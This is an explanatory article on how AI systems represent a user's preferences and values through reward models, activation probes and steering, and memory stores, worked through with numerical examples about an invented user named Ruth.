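# Representing a person's preferences and values inside AI systems: preference models, interpretability and memory

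## What it means for an AI system to represent a person's preferences

In AI research, a system represents a person's preferences when it holds information about what that person wants in a form it can use to choose its outputs. Recommender systems have long done this for films and purchases. Chat assistants do it more broadly, because people tell them about their health, work and families. These assistants run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large collections of text to predict what comes next. The information can be stored in the weights of a model trained on people's choices, in the numbers a chat model computes during a conversation, or in written notes that the system gives the model later. Researchers ask whether the information is right, whether the system's behaviour depends on it, and whether the person can see and change it.

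Ruth, an invented user, prefers short replies. She is training for a marathon in the spring. Her father is seriously ill, and being present for him matters more to her than anything else.

### Preference, goal and value

Ruth's liking for short replies is a preference because she ranks them above long ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Nobody can observe the ranking, so software usually infers it from a choice, as when Ruth taps the shorter of two answers. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson went further and suggested defining preferences by choices, with no mention of mental states. Economists have largely not accepted that definition, and Ruth's case suggests why. She might tap the shorter answer because the longer one contained a mistake, rather than because of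 its length.

The marathon is a goal, an outcome a person is trying to bring about, whether in one task or over years. Goals explain preferences that would otherwise look arbitrary. In the encyclopedia's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm or build a shelter. Similarly, Ruth prefers a six o'clock alarm in March but probably won't in May, when the race is over.

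Being present for her father is one of Ruth's values. A value is something a person treats as important across many situations and would give as a reason for a choice. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of values is widely used, writes in *Understanding values* (2022) that values transcend specific actions and situations, serve as standards for judging actions and people, and are ordered by importance. Valuing something means seeing it as a source of reasons and weighing it when it is relevant, which doesn't require wanting to have it. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) points out that one can value a colleague's leadership skills without wishing for them oneself. Ruth's value gives her a reason to skip a long run, to turn down a work trip, and to want a short reply when she is reading it in a hospital corridor.

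A value is also less specific than a preference. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) treats preferences as situational choices among the options on offer, and values as higher-order goals that someone has to interpret. The value "be present" could mean visiting, phoning every evening or moving back home for a while.

A person's choices are limited evidence of their values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that preference models capture what a person chose but not why. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how nine language models infer the reason behind a user's choices. They showed each model 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user in which a value and a style always went together. For instance, the user might always pick an option that avoided harm in formal language over one that served justice in informal language. Then they swapped the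 styles and asked which option the user would pick next. On average, the models followed the value in 30 per cent of cases and the style in the rest. Explicitly instructing the models to go by the value raised the rate somewhat, but it stayed below half.

The example choices fitted both readings equally well, so the 30 per cent measures a default guess more than an error. That default is a bad one for Ruth, because an assistant using it would conclude from her taps in the hospital corridor that she likes terse prose, without taking her father into account.

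### Three places to keep information about her

Developers train a reward model on human choices so that it scores responses by how much people would prefer them. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person picks one option over the other. Training adjusts the reward model's weights, the numbers that stay fixed when it is in use. Developers then train a chat model to produce responses that score well. Unless somebody trains a reward model for Ruth alone, her taps are only a few of the many rows in the training data.

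Activations are the lists of numbers that a neural network computes while it processes a text. When Ruth mentions the hospital, the chat model's activations change, and with them whatever it writes next. The part of the activations that encodes inferences about the person in the conversation is the user representation. (Many papers call it a "user model", which invites confusion with a separate model of the user.)

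A memory store is a saved set of written statements about a user. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes it as M = {m₁, …, mₙ}, where each m is a sentence such as "Ruth is training for a marathon". In the simplest design, which many deployed assistants use, the model receives all of M followed by the user's new query q.

| Where | Who writes it | How long it lasts | Who can read it |
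|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model weights | The developer's training run, from the choices of many people or of one | Until the developer trains a new version | Nobody directly; the developer can compare scores or study the internals |
| Activations | The chat model, from the text in front of it | One conversation | Researchers with access to the internals |
| Memory store | Software that extracts statements from conversations, or the user | Until somebody deletes or rewrites the entry | The provider, and the user if the product displays it |

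A note in the memory store can be accurate and still have no effect, because it influences the model only once the model processes it into activations.

### Her values, the model's beliefs, the model's tendencies

Suppose Ruth asks for a plan for the weekend and gets a long, cheerful page built around a 30-kilometre run. Perhaps that is what she wants. Perhaps the model has inferred from a memory entry that running is what she lives for, which is a belief about her and happens to be false. Or perhaps the model produces long, cheerful, sporty weekend plans for everybody, whatever it has inferred. ("Belief" here is shorthand for whatever makes the model's answers come out as if something were true of her. It implies nothing about consciousness.)

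Researchers can't tell these apart by reading one reply, but they can with different checks. They can ask Ruth what she values. They can change the evidence about her, for example by deleting the running entry, and see whether the plan changes. They can also remove her from the prompt completely and see whether the page is still cheerful.

The confusion also arises inside the network. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reviews work reporting that language models have directions in their activations for roles, personas and behavioural traits. The paper itself studies how the assistant's own habits show through when a language model plays the part of a user. Someone who finds a direction for warmth in the activations still has to establish whether it tracks Ruth's warmth or that of the assistant character the model is producing.

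### How researchers read and change activations

Nearly all chat models are transformers, networks that process text in layers and keep a running list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer reads from the list and adds to it. Real lists have thousands of entries. Suppose there were only three, and that after Ruth types "quick answer please, I'm at the hospital" the list at the last token is

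h = (2, 1, −1).

A list of three numbers is a vector, a point in three-dimensional space. A single entry may not mean anything by itself, because individual units often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction as a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

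A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. They collect activations from many conversations, mark which users wanted short replies, and fit one weight per entry plus a constant. Say the fit gives weights w = (1.5, −0.5, 0) and a constant of −1. Ruth's score is then

1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 + 0 × (−1) − 1 = 1.5,

which the usual logistic function converts to a probability of about 0.82 that she wants short replies. Another user, with activations (0, 1, −1), scores −1.5, or about 0.18. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) fits probes like this for 13 user attributes in three open models of seven to eight billion parameters.

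A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) edited written profiles of users and found that the model's activations shifted smoothly with each edit, which seemed encouraging for written memories. However, a probe for the genre that dominated each user's real reviews reached an accuracy of only 0.449, below the 0.530 from always guessing the most common genre. The profiles clustered by their wording and hardly at all by the users' tastes.

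**Steering** means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour. A common recipe takes the average activations over conversations with some property and subtracts the average over conversations without it. If the averages are (2, 1, 1) for people who want short replies and (0, 1, 0) for people who don't, the steering vector is (2, 0, 1). Adding half of it to the second user's activations gives

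(0, 1, −1) + 0.5 × (2, 0, 1) = (1, 1, −0.5).

The later layers carry on from there and, if the vector works, the reply gets shorter.

The steering vector in this example points in a different direction from the probe's weights, and the same mismatch occurs in real models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for detecting the concept was not the best one for steering. The best steering directions tended to be closer to the difference between the averages.

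A **sparse autoencoder** needs no labels in advance. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a few active features from a large dictionary. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector, z is the list of feature strengths (‖z‖₁ adds up their sizes), and λ sets the price of using features. Suppose the dictionary holds six directions and Ruth's vector switches on two of them: (1, 0, 0) at strength 2 and (0, 0.6, −0.8) at strength 1.25. Together they rebuild (2, 0.75, −1), which is close to (2, 1, −1) but not equal to it. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and attach a description, perhaps "asks for brevity" and "illness in the family". Those descriptions are hypotheses, and a wrong one can look convincing.

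### Why prediction does not show use

Even if a probe could detect with 95 per cent accuracy which users are caring for an ill parent, that wouldn't show that the model takes the parent into account.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent a feature of the world: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. A probe tests only whether the state carries the information. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it but does not represent the ink, because nobody's use of the map has anything to do with ink.

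A probe's result can also mislead. The information it detects may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. Or the probe may have learned to detect a correlate. For example, if people in hospitals type on their phones, a probe for "caring for a parent" might be detecting phone typing.

To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers intervene on it. Amnesic probing removes the probe's direction from the activations:

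h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

For Ruth and the short-reply probe, h·w and ‖w‖² both equal 2.5, so the operation subtracts w exactly once and leaves (0.5, 1.5, −1). The probe now gives her the same score as everyone else whose activations have gone through it. If the model's replies to her grow longer, that is evidence that the model was using what the operation removed. If they stay short, the result is inconclusive, as Barez and colleagues note, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

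Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a finer version of this test on a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. The model had to judge factual statements true or false under instructions to deceive. Using a sparse autoencoder, they listed the features most aligned with the probe and, separately, the features to which the model's answer was most sensitive. The lists overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Removing features that appeared on both flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. The probe-only features therefore had some effect, but anyone who took the features most aligned with the probe as the causes of the model's answers would mostly have picked the wrong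 ones. This is one probe in one model, and the flips ran almost entirely from "True" to "False", so the removal biased the model's answers without making them more honest.

A probe can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision model that counts objects and found that swapping some middle-layer activations between images changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from those activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that when a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't recover well. So if a probe finds no trace of Ruth's father, the model may still be using information about him.

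### What would count as a usable memory

Call a system's memory of what matters to Ruth usable if it meets five conditions:

- It persists, because Ruth should not have to explain her father's illness again each time she opens a new conversation.
- Ruth can read and correct it, because if the system has her down as someone who lives for running, she is the person best placed to notice.
- It records scope and priority, because "keep it short" applies to chat replies and not to the letter she is drafting to her father's consultant, and because her father comes first when a long run clashes with visiting hours.
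- It follows change, because the race will be over by summer and her father's condition will not stay as it is.
- It affects behaviour when it should, because an entry about her father is worthless if the assistant still books her a training camp abroad, and a nuisance if it turns up in an answer about spreadsheets.

According to Schwartz, values influence action when they are relevant in the context and important to the person. So besides listing what Ruth cares about, the system needs to record when each value applies (its scope) and how important it is to her (its priority).

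*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that people's preferences shift with age, with hunger and scarcity, and through the act of choosing. People's answers also depend on how a question is asked. An assistant that keeps asking Ruth whether the marathon still matters to her may change how much it matters.

Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 language models sets of memories together with queries to which some of those memories were irrelevant. The irrelevant memories distorted the median model's answers on 53 per cent of the items. The researchers had searched for items that provoke this failure, so the figure is a poor guide to how often it happens in everyday use. Their comparison with a control set, in which the memories were needed, is more informative. Performance on the two sets was only weakly correlated: GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of misuse, while Claude Opus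 4.5 was best at using a memory that the query called for.

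## Learning one person's preferences from their choices

To build a reward model, developers collect comparisons. Somebody reads a prompt x and two replies and picks one, and the software stores the chosen reply y⁺ and the rejected reply y⁻. With r(x, y) as the reward model's score for a reply, the Bradley–Terry formula is

P(y⁺ chosen over y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

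Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

This loss is 0.13 when the chosen reply scores 2 points higher than the other reply and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so the choices that the current scores get badly wrong influence training most.

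### Why one shared score averages people away

The reward r(x, y) does not depend on who made the choice. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case where this causes a problem, in which user A prefers a formal reply and user B prefers a casual one. If each picks their preferred reply 88 per cent of the time, a reward model trained only on A's choices would score the formal reply 2 points higher than the casual one and predict that A picks it with probability 0.88. A model trained only on B's choices would score the formal reply 2 points lower and predict that B picks it with probability 0.12.

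In the pooled data, the formal reply wins half the time. A single model fitted to this data has the lowest loss when it scores the two replies equally. It then predicts a 50% chance that each user will prefer the formal reply, which is wrong for both. Its average loss is 0.69, and more comparisons from A and B would not lower it. With a separate model for each user, the average loss is 0.37. Two replies that nobody can tell apart would also get equal scores, so a developer can't tell from the scores whether users disagree strongly or are indifferent.

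When two groups disagree, a score learned from their pooled choices favours the reply the larger group prefers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is choosing. Its example is an assistant for college applicants whose customers mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. With invented numbers, suppose 80 per cent of users find a reply without the grant better by 1 unit, and 20 per cent find a reply with it better by 10. Averaged over everyone, mentioning the grant is better by 1.2 units. But each comparison records only which reply the user preferred, not by how much, so Bradley–Terry training scores the reply without the grant higher by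 log 4, about 1.39.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this. With enough data on randomly drawn pairs, the pooled scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that rates each option by the average share of its comparisons it wins. Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. Suppose 60 users rank formal above casual above terse, and 40 rank casual above formal above terse. Formal wins 80 per cent of its comparisons on average and casual wins 70 per cent, so formal comes first. If the 40 pretend to like formal least, its share drops to 60 per cent while casual stays at 70, so casual comes first.

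The proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, trains the reward model to output a spread of possible scores for each reply. A wide spread suggests that the choices depended on something missing from the model's input. In a test on a dataset that mixed comparisons judged for helpfulness with comparisons judged for harmlessness, the spread identified cases where the two criteria conflicted. This helps developers who want to avoid contentious replies, but it doesn't show which side of a disagreement Ruth is on.

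### Variational Preference Learning: a vector inferred from past choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, made the person an input. Their reward is r(x, y, z), where z is a latent vector, a short list of numbers that summarises the user. Nobody fills it in by hand. The method (VPL) computes it from the user's earlier choices:

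1. A frozen language model turns each prompt with its reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. An encoder network combines the two embeddings from each past comparison into one vector.
3. A further layer merges those vectors into a mean and a variance for z.
4. The software draws a z from that distribution, attaches it to the embedding of a new reply, and passes both to a small network, the decoder, which outputs the score.

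Training on everybody's choices maximises

E[log P(y⁺ chosen over y⁻, given z)] − β · KL(q(z) ‖ N(0, I)),

where q(z) is the distribution that the encoder produces for a user. The first term is large when z helps to predict that user's choices. The second is a penalty, with weight β, on how far q(z) departs from a standard bell curve centred on zero, which discourages the network from memorising individual users. Someone new only needs to answer a few comparisons. The encoder computes a z from them, with no further training.

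Poddar and colleagues also could not recover absolute scores from choices, because only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Scores of 100 and 50 fit a choice exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0. In practice, different users' scores came out on very different scales, so the researchers replaced each raw score with the probability that the reply beats a sample of others, which always lies between 0 and 1.

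The method was tested on simulated users. In a dataset called Pets, two users agree on the best and worst animal but disagree about the middle two. On the pairs where they disagree, VPL predicted every choice correctly, while a shared model predicted 63 per cent. A harder test, UltraFeedback-P, uses replies already scored for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and simulates users who each choose by one quality. With two kinds of user and Llama 2 7B as the language model, VPL was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a shared model. With four kinds of user and the much smaller GPT-2, VPL was right 61 per cent of the time and the shared model 53 per cent. The set-up is equivalent to asking each person two to eight survey questions. But because each simulated user judges by a single criterion, the encoder only has to sort users into two or four groups, and Ruth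 would be harder to place in one.

*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that VPL often ends up not using z, a problem statisticians call posterior collapse. The decoder can make fairly good predictions from the full prompt and reply alone, and early in training z is mostly noise. Training can then bring the penalty down to zero by making the encoder output the same bell curve for everyone. z then carries no information, and the personalised model turns back into a shared one.

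To diagnose collapse, they create a fictitious user with opposite preferences by swapping the chosen and rejected replies in all of a user's comparisons, then run the encoder again. In a run that worked, the mean of z changed sign and its variance stayed the same. In a collapsed run, neither changed, so the encoder did not distinguish the user from their opposite.

Swap-guided Preference Learning makes this mirror image a training target. An extra loss term pushes the two means in opposite directions and keeps the variances aligned. The method also reshapes the bell curve into a more flexible distribution, and lets z affect the score more when z carries a clear signal. With four kinds of user and Llama 3.1 8B, VPL collapsed at all three penalty weights that Kim and Kim tried. It predicted 57.1 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 57.4 for a shared model and 62.2 for the swap-guided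 version. In a separate run on a smaller Llama model, the swap-guided version still reached 61.4 per cent after Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the choices to imitate careless users.

With only two kinds of user, latent vectors helped little. The shared model was 62.6 per cent accurate, VPL 62.7 and the swap-guided version 63.7. VPL's z still varied from user to user, so z can contain information about the user without improving the predictions. These gains are far smaller than those Poddar and colleagues reported, probably in part because of the choice of test pairs. A shared model can't beat 50 per cent on pairs where two equally common kinds of user disagree, so its score of 62.6 suggests that both kinds agreed on many of Kim and Kim's pairs. Poddar and colleagues had filtered out such pairs.

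### Low-rank reward modelling: weights over shared directions

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start from an assumption that film recommenders have long relied on: people differ, but they differ along a small number of shared dimensions. Their formula is

r = e(x, y) · V · w.

Here e(x, y) is the embedding of the prompt and reply, a list of 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model. V is a table with one column for each shared direction, so e · V gives the reply one score per direction. Each user has their own weights w, which are never negative and add up to 1.

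Suppose there are three directions, which happen to track brevity, thoroughness and warmth. A short reply scores (2, −1, 0) on them and a long one (−1, 2, 1). If Ruth's weights are (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), her rewards are

short: 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = 1.3
long: 0.7 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = −0.3

The short reply scores 1.6 higher, so the model predicts that she picks it with probability 0.83. For another user with the same V but weights (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), the short reply scores 2 lower and the probability is 0.12.

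Training fits V and the weights of all known users together. For a new user, the software keeps V fixed and fits only that user's weights, w, which takes far fewer choices than fitting thousands of numbers would.

Because LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, a single direction can't represent somebody who dislikes what others like. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on simulated users with opposed tastes. LoRe with one direction predicted 51 per cent of their choices, no better than chance. Allowing negative weights on that direction raised the figure to 89 per cent, which LoRe needed a second direction to match.

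One variant, *FaST* (2025), starts with named features and uses a questionnaire to learn only how much weight each user gives them. Another, *One Adapts to Any* (2026), trains the starting values of w so that they need only a few adjustments for a new person.

### Overconfidence, and how large the gains are

A fitted weight doesn't show how many choices it is based on, so one fitted to nine looks as definite as one fitted to nine hundred. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) presents a method related to LoRe. When Lee and colleagues tested this method on simulated users, it predicted 94 per cent of choices for users in its training data and 81 per cent for new users with nine choices each. A shared model predicted about 90 per cent for both groups.

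Lee and colleagues' method, variational reward factorization (VRF), keeps LoRe's weighted sum and adds a measure of uncertainty. An encoder turns each of the user's past choices into a bell curve over possible tastes, and the method combines these curves, counting narrower ones more heavily. The combined curve narrows as choices accumulate. Each shared direction also has a bell curve, and directions whose curves are closer to the user's get more weight in the sum.

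The doubt also affects the prediction. Let μ be the weighted average of one reply's leads over the other across the directions, and s² the weighted variance of those leads. VRF predicts σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8)), where Bradley–Terry would predict σ(μ). In Ruth's example, the short reply leads by 3 on brevity and trails by 3 on thoroughness and by 1 on warmth. With her weights, μ is 1.6 and s² is 4.84, so the prediction drops from 0.83 to 0.72. If all her weight were on brevity, s² would be 0 and the two predictions would be the same.

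Lee and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets. PersonalLLM consists of simulated users, each a weighted mixture of ten reward models. TL;DR contains annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. PRISM records how people from 75 countries rated replies in live conversations with 21 language models. The last four columns give the percentage of choices predicted correctly, averaged over known and new users.

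| Dataset | Users | Choices per known / new user | Shared model | VPL | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse version | 2,000 simulated | 45 / 9 | 90.4 | 86.6 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| TL;DR | 40 annotators | 150 / 50 | 60.9 | 57.7 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| PRISM | 1,246 people | 9 / 10 | 60.1 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 61.8 |

VPL did worse than the shared model on all three, and LoRe beat the shared model only on TL;DR. According to Eldagla and colleagues, a preprocessing bug affected the higher accuracies that Bose and colleagues published for LoRe. VRF did best on all three, but its largest gain, 4.9 points, was on simulated users whose tastes were built as weighted sums, as the method assumes. For real people, the gain over the shared model was 2.0 points on TL;DR and 1.7 on PRISM.

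The gain from personalisation is small. In *PEBS* (2026), a shared reward model with seven billion parameters predicted 64 per cent of the choices of PRISM users it had not trained on, about three points more than a version with half a billion. *PEBS* split the data differently, so its results can't be compared directly with those in the table. Still, using a bigger shared model seems to help at least as much as personalisation does, and Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit from per-user terms on PRISM.

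The better argument for VRF may be its calibration. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 percentage points with the shared model to 2.7. Even if an assistant predicts Ruth's choice only slightly better than before, a reasonable estimate of its own uncertainty lets it ask her when it matters. On TL;DR with 150 choices per annotator, however, the gap grew slightly.

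### Asking informative questions

With nine or ten choices per person, it matters which comparisons the system asks about. Statisticians treat this as experimental design. Let d be the list of differences between two replies on the shared directions, and p the predicted probability that Ruth picks the first. Under Bradley–Terry, her answer adds

p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

to the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how tightly the answers so far pin down her weights. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the outcome is a toss-up, and falls to about 0.02 when the model is already 98 per cent sure. The factor d dᵀ records which directions the question tests.

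Suppose a person's weights for brevity and warmth are unknown, and two questions are available, each with a pair of replies the person is equally likely to choose between. One pair differs by 2 in brevity alone, the other by 2 in warmth alone. Asking the brevity question twice gives the matrix diag(2, 0), which leaves the warmth weight undetermined, while asking each question once gives diag(1, 1), which provides some information about both weights.

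*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, the error in the estimated weights is at most a constant times the inverse of this matrix. A system can therefore lower a bound on its error by asking more informative questions. Calculating the matrix requires p, which depends on the weights the system is trying to learn, so the method starts by treating all the options as equally likely. A variant updates the probabilities after each batch of answers.

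They tested it on image styles, with GPT-4.1-mini standing in for the user and picking which of four images best matched a style such as noir or watercolour. The questions their method chose led to about 60 per cent accuracy on new choices, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Random questions led to lower accuracy when there were few rounds. But even the shortest run took sixty choices, in ten rounds of six, which is probably more than most people would be willing to make.

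Poddar and colleagues choose the questions whose answers are expected to reveal the most about z. In simulated control tasks, this took half as many questions as random selection to reach the same performance. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* actively chooses questions to learn each chat user's weights. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cautions that the formulas rely on local approximations, and that researchers have not fully studied how good these are when the reward model is a deep network.

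Better questions make the estimate of Ruth's weights more precise. They do nothing about a mistaken assumption on how her weights turn into choices.

### What choices cannot reveal

Suppose Ruth taps the shorter reply every single time. Here are three explanations:

- She likes short replies and picks what she likes.
- She likes long replies and always picks what she likes least.
- She doesn't care about length and has a habit of tapping the shorter one.

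All three predict the same taps. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) generalises this point. It describes a person by a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is how the person gets from wants to actions, including any errors. The person's behaviour is p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the argument already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

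Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer who prefers the simplest explanation will pick the wrong ones, even though the second explanation seems contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any program that describes a planner and a reward can also produce the behaviour with one more step, which applies the planner to the reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than a plain description of the behaviour. The third explanation is little more than that description plus an instruction to ignore the reward, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. The second is the first with a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward, which adds almost no length. A faithful account of a human being, with all their real biases, is longer than the third and no shorter than the second.

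Program length depends on the programming language, so somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but they would already have to know that explanation.

Reward models avoid the problem only by assuming a planner. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose at random but are more likely to pick the option they value more. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, one that observation alone can't supply. It works well when people's mistakes are random, but poorly when they are systematic. For example, if Ruth's phone cuts off long replies and she taps whichever one she can read to the end, the reward model will learn that she values brevity.

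*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) accepts the conclusion and argues that learning values has to be at least partly supervised, with normative assumptions as the labelled examples. Some of these assumptions are so familiar that people rarely state them, for instance that somebody who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry. Others settle conflicts, such as a rule that moral values outweigh matters of taste. Nobody could write out the full list by hand. A language model has presumably picked up many of these assumptions from human writing, but the models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested mostly attributed people's choices to style rather than values when both explanations fitted equally well.

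*Human irrationality* (2021) argues that the ways people are irrational carry information about what they want, provided the observer models the irrationality correctly. In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, a perfectly consistent chooser reveals only the order of their preferences, while someone who sometimes picks their second-best option also reveals that the top two are close in value to them. But the paper also finds that wrongly assuming people are rational can leave the observer worse off than learning nothing from their behaviour.

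A third reply is that a person's values are connected. According to *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), people value many things as means to other things they value, so an observer who knows some of a person's values can infer more. If Miriam gets a flu shot, she values being vaccinated, most likely because she values her health. An observer can use that to predict choices they haven't yet seen her make. This method only reduces the problem, because it needs a few correctly identified values to start from.

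Armstrong and Mindermann's argument seems right when behaviour is the only evidence, but how much it matters depends on the use. The three explanations work equally well for predicting Ruth's next tap. They lead to different actions when a system acts for her in a situation where she hasn't chosen before, such as drafting the letter to her father's consultant. Asking her would usually settle which explanation is right. Believing her answer is a further normative assumption, but it is much safer than assuming that she never taps for a bad reason.

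Hidden context causes errors even when the reward model accounts for who is choosing. Ruth wants short replies in the hospital corridor and may want long ones at her desk. If short replies score 2 points higher than long ones in the corridor and 2 points lower at her desk, and she is in each place equally often, her personal reward model averages the two and learns a difference of 0. The best solution is to supply the missing context as an input, as VPL does with the person. That takes data, and splitting nine choices between the corridor and the desk leaves very few for each.

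An uncertainty estimate can indicate that something is missing, but not what. Lee and colleagues describe one PRISM user who made three consistent choices and another whose ten choices were spread over five styles. Both had raised uncertainty scores, 0.75 and 0.56 respectively. The system would need to ask the first user more questions, and to find out what the second user's choices depend on.

### What the training produces

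These methods produce a rule for scoring replies. The part specific to Ruth is a latent vector or a handful of weights (Lee and colleagues used twelve directions for PRISM), and neither is easy to interpret. Eldagla and colleagues point out that when weights can be negative, a developer can mix the directions in V and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any score. A weight of 0.7 on the third direction therefore has no fixed meaning.

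Lee and colleagues had a language model label their directions from examples, and the labels, such as "direct & structured" and "conversational & natural", mostly describe writing style. *FaST*'s named features make the weights readable, but a reader still can't tell from a high weight on brevity whether Ruth is impatient or was standing in a corridor.

The weights also don't express priorities, because in a weighted sum enough of one thing makes up for a lack of any other. If Ruth's weights are 0.3 for brevity and 0.7 for whatever helps her to be with her father, a reply that is 3 points better on brevity beats one that is 1 point better at helping her be with him, by 0.9 to 0.7. She would say that her father comes first, but a weighted sum can put him first for every possible pair of replies only if brevity has a weight of zero.

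She can correct the reward model only by making more choices, and the standard loss gives choices from before the marathon the same weight as choices from after it.

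## Finding out what a reward model rewards

A reward model's score is a single number and doesn't show what the model is rewarding. To find out, developers can examine the choices the model learned from, or the trained network itself.

### Describing the choices

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from the choices and need no list of suspected causes. Each row of their data holds a prompt, two replies A and B, and a record of which one somebody chose. The method has four steps:

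1. An embedding model turns each reply into 1,536 numbers, and the software subtracts B's numbers from A's. The result represents how the two replies differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder rewrites that difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A feature is positive when A has more of some property and negative when B does.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". A second language model gets only the phrase and judges which reply it fits better in 300 other pairs. The researchers drop the feature if these judgements don't correlate with its values.
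4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the choices:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. Including ℓ matters because people often favour longer replies, so a feature that merely correlates with length would otherwise look important. With α = 0, β = 0.5, z = 2 and two replies of equal length, the predicted probability that A wins is 0.73. A large β shows a correlation but doesn't prove that the feature caused anyone's choice.

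The first three steps show which preferences a dataset can measure, without using the choices people made. If the two replies in every pair were equally long, for example, people's choices couldn't show a preference for short replies.

PRISM and Community Alignment, the two most important datasets for personalisation, differ a lot in how their replies vary. PRISM has about 1,500 participants, and Community Alignment has about 15,000 in five countries. Participants in both were asked to start conversations that touched on their values, and both datasets record who made each choice. PRISM's replies come from many different models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion at all. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four replies designed to reflect diverse values. These replies are similar in style but differ in content, for instance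 in whether they mention the environment or recommend something luxurious. A developer could learn about Ruth's father from her choices only if some of the replies took him into account and others didn't.

### What people chose, and where datasets disagree

Movva and colleagues analysed five more datasets: votes between chatbots on the website LMArena, upvotes on Reddit comments, the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, the safety comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF, and the data mixture used to train a model called Tulu 3. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

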